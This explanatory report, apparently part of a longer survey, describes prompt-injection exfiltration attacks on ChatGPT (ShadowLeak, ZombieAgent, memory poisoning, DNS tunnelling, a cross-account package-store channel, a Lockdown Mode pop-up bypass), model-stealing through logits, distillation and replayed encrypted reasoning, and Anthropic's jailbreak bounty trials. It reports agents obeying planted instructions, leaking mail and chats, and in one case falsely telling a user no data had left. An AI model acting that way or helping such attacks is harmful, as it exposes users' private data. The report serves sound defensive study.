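| Lockdown Mode bypass | Use a crafted prompt, custom chatbot or shared chat | A pop-up window | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

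### An email that gave orders to Deep Research

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other accounts as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which the attacker sends the victim an email that looks like routine office business but contains instructions for Deep Research, perhaps in white text on a white background. When the victim later asks Deep Research to review the day's mail, it reads the planted email with the rest, finds an employee's name and home address in another message, adds them to a URL the attacker controls, and opens it.

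Radware calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. They do have to connect their mailbox and ask the agent to do something that involves reading it. In the demonstration, the agent sent out a name and address, but it could have sent other contents of the mailbox. Radware expects the same pattern to work with shared documents, calendars and chat messages, though it demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

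The first attempts failed because the agent recognised a plain request to send out personal data as malicious, and it also refused when the email presented the request as the user's own. The researchers came to see the model and the software that carries out its actions as separate obstacles. They could convince the model fairly easily that the task was legitimate, but its attempts to open a suspicious address often failed. The model displayed part of its reasoning, which helped them see what it was doing at each stage.

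In the successful version, the agent first encoded the data in a standard format that anyone can decode. According to Radware, this worked because the lower layer of software then received only a harmless-looking string. In the same way, disguised text got past the output filters meant to prevent prompt extraction. Radware says the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests but does not say how many tests it ran.

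Earlier attacks relied on an image that loaded in the victim's browser, where an employer's security software might notice the request. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's own servers, so neither the victim nor the employer could see it. Radware mentions no real victims, which is weak evidence that there were none, because a victim would have had almost nothing to notice and OpenAI is better placed than anyone else to check.

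Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it a month later. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

### An address for every letter

Eight days later, Radware sent OpenAI a new attack. By then, OpenAI had forbidden ChatGPT to alter web addresses, so it could open an address exactly as it found it but could not, for example, add somebody's name to the end.

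Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that supplies a separate, ready-made address for every letter and digit, and one for the space. The agent finds a secret and spells it out by opening the matching addresses one at a time, and the attacker reads the result from the website's log. ChatGPT alters none of the addresses, and none contains private data. The information is in the choice between them. If the order of the visits is known, k visits to a set of N addresses can carry at most

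k log₂ N bits

With one address for each of the 26 letters, ten digits and a space, N is 37 and each visit carries about 5.2 bits. Ten visits can distinguish 37¹⁰ strings, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁵, enough for a short name or a phone number. An attacker willing to wait for more visits would need only two addresses. Because visits can arrive out of order, Radware made a separate set of addresses for each position in the secret. A block of ten characters needed 360 addresses for the letters and digits alone.

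The email attack stole data once. To make the theft continue, Radware used ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user from one chat to the next. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected accounts, so a chat that had used Gmail, for example, could not then use memory. Radware found that a chat could still use memory first and then Gmail. It put instructions in a file, and when the user shared the file, ChatGPT stored two new rules in its memory. One was to read a certain email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The other was to save any sensitive information the user shared. After that, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered each question, even in new chats.

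In another version, the agent sent email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which mailed the same instructions to each address, much as Greshake and colleagues had warned. Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, which made ChatGPT give harmful advice. No data left the account in that case, so limits on sending data would not have prevented it.

Bugcrowd, the company that handles these reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days. The fix came 81 days after the first report. SecurityBrief US's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026) covered the disclosure on 8 January. As with ShadowLeak, Radware describes only its own demonstrations, not attacks by anyone else.

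### Checking where an address came from

Before ShadowLeak, OpenAI already had a check on web addresses, called url_safe, that let ChatGPT visit approved sites even when a chat contained untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, a post on a security blog, reports that the approved sites included a Microsoft domain where anyone can open a storage account and read that account's access logs. The blogger had told OpenAI about several such gaps in October 2024 and found some still unfixed the following year.

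OpenAI later explained why it, too, thinks lists of trusted sites fall short. A trusted site may redirect the visitor to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. In January 2026 the company described a newer check, which is based on the exact address. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records the addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT may automatically load only these addresses, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning.

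OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the mechanism Safe Url and says Deep Research and the company's browser, Atlas, also use it. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI responded to ZombieAgent by restricting which links from emails the agent may open.

This check should stop Radware's version of ZombieAgent, as long as the crawler has not seen the attacker's addresses. But an attacker who got a few dozen pages into the public index beforehand might still be able to send out data through the choice of which pages ChatGPT opens. OpenAI promises only that the check prevents user data from leaking quietly through the address itself, and treats it as one defence among several.

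### A container that could still look up names

ChatGPT can also write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI said could not make direct requests to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a gap in this isolation. The container blocked ordinary connections but still let programs look up domain names.

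In a domain name system (DNS) lookup, a computer queries a chain of servers for the numerical address that belongs to a name. The chain can end at a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner sees the names being looked up. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data in small pieces, each written as an invented name within that domain, and can send data back in the answers. Security specialists call this DNS tunnelling.

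The victim had to either paste a prompt that the attacker had written or open a malicious GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that another user has built. Many people copy prompts from websites, and Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise one as a free way to get paid features, which would also explain any strange-looking text in it. Each later message could then leak. Depending on the instruction, the attacker might receive the user's own words, text from uploaded files or the model's conclusions, which could be worth more than the files.

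In one demonstration, a user gave laboratory results to a GPT that acted as a personal doctor, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks for the user's approval before a GPT sends data to an outside service, but here it did not. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point, the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer.

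Training a model to rank instructions protects less against these attacks than against a planted email. An email has no authority in OpenAI's ranking, but a pasted prompt arrives as the user's own message and a GPT's instructions presumably rank with an operator's, so the model is supposed to follow both.

The same channel let the researchers send commands to the container and get the results back without involving the model, so the model's safety training did not apply to those commands. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem. Check Point does not mention any real attackers using the channel.

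### A software store that two accounts could write to

In September 2026 Check Point reported a different gap in the same containers. Programs often need extra software packages, which OpenAI supplied through an internal installation of JFrog Artifactory, a system for storing them. Different users' containers could not connect to each other, but they could all connect to Artifactory.

According to the Italian article *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* from IlSoftware.it, the credentials inside each container let a program download stored files and change some of their tags. Check Point wrote a test value in a tag from one ChatGPT account and read it from another. Anyone with a ChatGPT container could have used the store to leave messages for someone else's container.

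To steal data this way, an attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's chat, but didn't need a password or a server. The victim could paste a prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a GPT with the instruction in its settings, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, but also looked for a command in the tags, read the victim's Gmail and left the result for the attacker's account to collect.

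How much data was at risk depended on which accounts the victim had connected. The one visible sign was a small label reading "Talked to Gmail", but Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), a Japanese report, notes that it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail. eSecurity Planet describes a demonstration by Check Point and mentions no real victims.

Two separate failures made the attack possible. First, the model followed an instruction unrelated to the user's question and used the user's mail to do so. Second, the software store let one customer's container write a value that another customer's container could read, an ordinary isolation failure that could happen in a system with no language model.

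The attack needed both failures. The writable tags alone would have let two people pass notes, but a stranger could not have used them to pick an account and read its mail. If the attacker had only planted the instruction, the model might have read the mail but would have needed another way to deliver it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains Check Point's name for the problem, "coerced insider", by saying that the attacker persuades the agent instead of exploiting a vulnerability. That explanation describes the model's part in the attack but omits the part played by the store.

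OpenAI removed the channel by shutting down the Artifactory installation, but Mynavi News points out that the underlying idea of misusing an agent's permissions remains. eSecurity Planet quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

### Lockdown Mode and the pop-up window

By then OpenAI was also offering a broader defence, called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February as an optional setting for enterprise, education and healthcare customers, and the company extended it to personal accounts from 4 June. The setting is meant to block the last step of an attack, in which the data leaves, and does not try to recognise malicious instructions. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that planted text may still reach the model and spoil its answers.

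With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones and doesn't fetch images from the web. It also can't download files for analysis or use Deep Research or agent mode, which lets it carry out tasks on websites. Fixed settings impose these limits, so an attacker can't remove them by prompting the model. Lockdown Mode would probably have blocked ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent as Radware demonstrated them, because both needed ChatGPT to open a live web address.

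The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how Check Point got around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page when the page's code appears in a chat. The preview runs in a sandbox, which keeps it away from the user's data and stops it from contacting other sites without consent. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups, and a page nested inside the preview could open one. The new window was outside the sandbox, so Lockdown Mode's limits did not apply to it.

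An attacker could have delivered the page through a crafted prompt, a malicious GPT or a shared chat. The page could have sent out the user's messages, and in the desktop application this required no click. The attacker also controlled what the window displayed, so they could have shown a fake ChatGPT update to persuade the victim to install malware. The Hacker News describes these as possible attacks and reports no actual thefts.

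A week earlier, Parameter Labs had published another flaw in the same preview feature. Check Point told The Hacker News that this flaw was different from its own. In the Parameter Labs attack, the victim opened a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation and clicked the preview, though some previews opened without a click. The attacker's code then ran as part of the ChatGPT website, with enough access to the victim's logged-in session to take over the account. Check Point's method opened a window outside the sandbox and its network limits. OpenAI had fixed the Lockdown Mode flaw seven weeks before The Hacker News described it.

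### Closing routes or limiting access

OpenAI's ban on altering addresses was a narrow rule about one route, and ZombieAgent got around it without breaking it. All three of Check Point's attacks went through gaps in broader limits on what data can leave. For example, the container was supposed to have no direct internet access, and Lockdown Mode was supposed to restrict every outbound request that might carry data to an attacker.

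Broad limits still have an advantage over training a model to resist planted instructions. The gaps that Check Point found were ordinary software flaws, and once engineers have removed the permission to open pop-ups, no prompt can restore it. Training gives no such assurance, because an attacker can always reword the instructions. In ShadowLeak, the agent refused Radware's first versions but accepted a later one.

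It is difficult to find every route by which data can leave. Domain-name lookups and the tags on stored packages were not meant for sending messages, but both became channels because someone outside could observe the result. To account for this, OpenAI advises administrators using Lockdown Mode not to let ChatGPT make changes, even in a trusted app, unless they are confident that a malicious person cannot see the effect. A comment on a public web page, for example, could carry private data as easily as a web address could. In workspaces managed by an administrator, Lockdown Mode does not automatically switch off every app, so its strength depends partly on the administrator's choices.

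Limiting what the assistant can read avoids this problem, because data it can't read can't leave by any route, including undiscovered ones. Without a connected mailbox, ShadowLeak would have had no mail to take, and the cross-account attack could have taken only whatever else the session could reach. But these limits can't protect the conversation itself, which the assistant has to read to answer. The outbound channel and the Lockdown Mode bypass both exposed the conversation.

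Another option is to let the assistant read private data and strangers' text, but never in the same session. OpenAI's rule about memory and connected accounts partly did this. It failed because it covered only one order of events, which is a flaw in the rule rather than the principle. But full separation would prevent some useful work. To summarize an inbox, the assistant has to read private messages together with messages from strangers, and ShadowLeak arrived as one of those messages.

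ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which eSecurity Planet recommends, requires the user's approval before a connected app does anything. In the September attack, the label came too late, but a request to read Gmail in the middle of an unrelated question might have alerted the victim. The setting would have been less useful against ShadowLeak, because that victim had asked ChatGPT to read the mail. People also stop reading approval requests when they appear often, the same drawback OpenAI sees in frequent warnings about links.

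OpenAI says most users do not need Lockdown Mode, which it intends for people such as executives and security teams. Willison infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. The five attacks support that inference, since all of them worked against a product that already had several layers of defence. Stricter limits would disrupt some tasks much more than others, however. The appliance shop's chatbot does not need to open addresses it finds in product reviews, so the shop could remove that ability and lose nothing. But a person who uses Deep Research to compare their own mail with the live web needs all three conditions that make the theft possible.

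## Parts of the model itself, stolen or copied through queries

The parameters of models like ChatGPT and Claude stay on the company's servers, but every answer depends on them, so a large enough collection of answers contains information about them. In 2024 researchers used such answers to work out the exact size of a hidden part of five OpenAI models and to recover a whole layer from two of them. Competitors can copy a model more crudely by collecting its answers in bulk and training their own model on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complained of such copying in 2026.

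### The hidden vector behind the scores

To choose the next token, an LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the step that produces the scores. By then, the model has condensed the whole text into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. The final layer multiplies this vector by a table of parameters, W:

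z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden vector, and z is the list of scores. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers, so the scores cannot vary independently. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows how this reveals the size. The attacker sees only the last three columns.

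| Token | Row of W (hidden) | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| refund | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| sorry | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The hidden vectors for the three prompts are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0). In every row, the score for C is twice the score for A minus the score for B, and the same would be true of the row for any further prompt. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the size of the hidden vector.

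With a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and puts the lists of scores side by side in a matrix Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q cannot exceed h, and in practice it almost always reaches h. Rounding errors obscure the exact rank, so the researchers calculated Q's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, it came at 757, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

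The same matrix reveals the layer itself, up to a linear transformation. In the toy model, columns A and B form a four-by-two table that could replace W if the hidden vectors changed to match. The attacker therefore gets W·G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. More queries don't reveal G, because different combinations of W and hidden vectors can produce the same scores. For example, if a company halved every entry of W and doubled every hidden vector, all the scores would stay the same.

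### From five probabilities to a full list

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that displayed all the scores. OpenAI's API reported the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of up to 300 tokens, for example to make a chatbot less likely to use certain words.

The researchers combined the two features. They added a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice, R. Softmax shifts all the reported logarithms by the same amount, so the shift disappears when one is subtracted from another:

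zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

The API reports yᵢ and y_R, and the attacker chose B, so the equation gives the score of token i relative to R. The attacker then moves on to the next four tokens. Finding only the hidden size takes less work, since any set of more than h tokens is enough.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
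| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attack and confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The researchers recovered the layer only for ada and babbage, and both recovered layers matched the real ones almost perfectly after the researchers accounted for the linear transformation. They did not recover the other three layers, to protect the models, and they later deleted the data.

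OpenAI also asked them not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had independently found the same weakness, which they described in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

### Changes to the interfaces

OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues say these changes resemble the defenses they proposed, but they don't describe the changes in detail. One proposal was to refuse any request that used both the bias and the reported probabilities, because having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining two settings that together gave the probabilities of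 the prompt's own tokens.

Hiding the probabilities would not have protected the scores, because an attacker who can still set a token's bias can raise it until that token becomes the model's first choice. The amount needed reveals the token's score. Removing the bias setting would stop this, but developers use it to control what a model writes. A list of forbidden tokens would give them some of that control without exposing the scores.

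Scores can reveal details of a model's input as well as its parameters. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details of an input that the user's question had not asked about.

### Why the attack stops at one layer

The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has about 131 million parameters (4,096 × 32,000), roughly 2% of the total. An attacker who has it still can't run the model, because the other layers compute the hidden vector.

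Linear algebra works on the final layer because that layer is a single matrix multiplication. The earlier layers contain attention and other non-linear steps, so their effects do not show up in the rank of a matrix. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers. Older attacks had exactly recovered small neural networks by making tiny changes to the input numbers and measuring the effect on the output. An LLM accepts only whole tokens, so an attacker cannot make such small changes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, still considered complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

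The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. A competitor could not have built a product from it, but might have learned something from the hidden size, which often indicates how large the whole model is.

### Training a copy on the answers

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities and has little need of its exact parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. To distil a rival's model, the developer sends it many prompts x, stores the answers y, and adjusts the student S to minimise

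Σ L(S(x), y)

The sum is over all stored pairs, and L measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's. The student can have a different size and architecture, so the developer does not need to know the teacher's internals.

Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* recounts that Google researchers described distillation in 2015. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but the major providers' terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

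That rule is difficult to enforce because each request may look normal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send it, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### The accusations of 2026

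In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
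| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Anthropic linked the traffic to the three companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It says some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

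OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the letter described Chinese companies using third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Google blamed private companies around the world and researchers for the distillation attacks, and said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. By September, Google described campaigns of more than 100 million requests.

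That month the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

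### Denials and doubts

Moonshot denied in July creating Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. China rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures if the US used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

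The agencies' warning contains at least one error. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. This is a reason not to rely on the list for details, though it does not clear DeepSeek.

How much the copying helped is also unclear. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not measure them precisely. Counts of accounts and exchanges only measure how much somebody collected, and a developer might have built much the same model without that data.

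Critics have also pointed out that the American companies trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. They can fairly call the companies inconsistent, but this doesn't show whether the copying took place.

### Why companies hide the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning, partly because the full text would help a competitor train a copy. A model trained on the full reasoning behind a mathematics answer can learn to imitate each step, instead of having to find a way to reach the answer from the answer alone.

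*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a test of whether hiding the reasoning text prevents this. The researchers took an open model that displays its reasoning and trained a second model to reconstruct that reasoning from the question, a summary and the answer. They then collected summaries and answers to 10,000 questions from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173, and used the second model to reconstruct the reasoning. Finally, they trained a small student model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the reconstructions. The table shows the student's scores on two tests, one of mathematics and one of science and mathematics.

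| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| A weak open model's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with the weak model's help | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with R1's help | 76.0% | 43.7% |

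Training on the answers alone made this student slightly worse, and adding the summaries made it much worse. Reconstructed reasoning helped in both cases, so GPT-5.4 mini's output was still useful to a copier even with the original reasoning hidden. But with the weak model's help, the student scored only two or three points higher than with no training. On JEEBench, the student did just as well learning directly from R1, which is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini and shows its reasoning openly.

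OpenAI's own results are also mixed. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal OpenAI study that compared student models trained on exact reasoning with student models trained on what users normally see. According to a Spanish report, OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the models trained on exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, they did better only when they could use the largest amount of computing tested, and they did worse with less.

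### Encrypted reasoning that another model could read

Some providers hide a model's reasoning by encrypting it. To avoid storing it themselves, they send the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted these blocks in other conversations, from other users and often with other models. An attacker could take a block from a well-protected model and get a weaker model from the same company to write out its contents. The provider decrypted the block for the weaker model, so the attacker did not have to break the encryption.

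The researchers had no original text to compare with the recovered reasoning, so they checked its length. On 120 programming problems, it usually had about as many tokens as the provider had billed for. They estimated that decoding 10,000 blocks would cost about $720.

The flaw also exposed customers. Developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents, and the researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 such sessions. They found 62 API keys and 33 passwords in the logs of real users. Some of these secrets appeared nowhere in the visible text, possibly because the user had removed them before publishing and could not see the encrypted copy.

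Others were already using the same method before the researchers published in August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract reasoning that began in early July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved was working together, and it did not say how many attempts succeeded. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of replaying encrypted reasoning in new sessions.

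The three providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks then stopped working. In October Anthropic said copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

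### Answers that a company has to sell

OpenAI and Google could restrict the bias setting with little effect on most customers, and a provider can hide its model's reasoning and still sell the answers. But it has to show customers the answers, which are all a copier needs to begin. The three US agencies suggest subtly altering the replies sent to suspected copiers so that the replies are less useful for training. But if the provider suspects the wrong customer, that customer pays for worse answers and may never find out.

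The law gives companies limited protection against this copying. Tiwari (2026) argues in *Learning or Extraction?* that distillation is "not obviously illegal" in the United States. Copyright there requires a human author, so it does not cover a model's output. Trade secret law is hard to apply to answers that anyone with an account can get, although a federal appeals court has held that using a bot to collect 43 million public insurance quotes was improper. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI suggests that a trade secret claim would be stronger if the copier had obtained full hidden reasoning, which gives companies another reason to hide it.

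A provider can sue a customer who breaks its terms, but those terms do not bind someone who gets the model's answers second-hand. Some foreign developers have reportedly been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Because these buyers never query the model themselves, the provider has no suspicious traffic to detect and no account to ban.

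## Refused behaviour: Anthropic's public trials of its safeguards

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, but a jailbreak may still get Claude to provide it. Since 2024 the company has paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that also defeat a second defence, a set of programs that check what users send and what Claude writes.

These trials have relied mostly on people. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that a program could generate jailbreak text automatically. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes such programs as slow and expensive, and says that skilled people routinely do better.

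### Grading a forbidden answer

A forbidden answer has no original text to compare it with, so a trial needs another way to grade it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade the answers in Anthropic's first trial. They put each forbidden question to a model that had not been trained to refuse, and turned the key points of its answers into a marking scheme. An answer obtained by an attacker passed if it earned at least half as many points as that model's answers earned on average.

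Some attackers exploited the marking scheme instead of getting past the safeguards. In most of the highest-scoring reports, they had either reworded a question until it was almost harmless or drawn out very long answers that earned points for their length. When the researchers tried a sample of the trial's prompts on the model without its safeguards, only about 16% succeeded, probably because attackers had changed what the questions meant.

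Disguising a question to get past a safeguard can also make the model worse at answering it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) disguised a test of graduate-level science questions in two ways used in jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

The attacker may also know part of the answer already. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, accounts for what an attacker could get elsewhere. It gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero for the same output, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

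### What the classifiers do

Anthropic's second layer is a set of classifiers, models trained to recognise harmful content. The company first writes a "constitution", a list of what is allowed and forbidden. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, which the researchers then vary by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers train on the results. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

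In the first version, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked Claude's output. After every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless answers.

Participants in the trials searched for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because a novice making a weapon would need many correct answers and could not tell which ones were wrong. To illustrate, they use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's results. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is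 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

This choice disappointed Willison, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. His objection is strongest for expert attackers. A trained chemist stuck on one step needs only one answer, so the calculation about ten in a row does not apply.

### The private and public rounds

Anthropic ran the first round privately through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for people who report security flaws, and then opened a week-long public round. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, describes the public round.

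| | Private round, 2024 | Public round, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242–7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Prizes offered | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 for the first to pass every question, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
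| Passed every question | Nobody | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, plus 1 borderline |

Participants in the private round knew how the system was built and could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. They sent in 113 reports. Nine had passing answers to more than six questions, but none had more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, and only four included one to the hardest.

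One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had detected harmful content. They did not count it against the classifiers, although a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict to sell. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The company tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with the classifiers.

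People did better than the prepared prompts. The public round used the newer technique to guard against questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic called borderline, partly because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question. The automated grader mistakenly refused to mark about 1% of submissions, but most people ran it again.

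### Cheaper classifiers and fewer flaws

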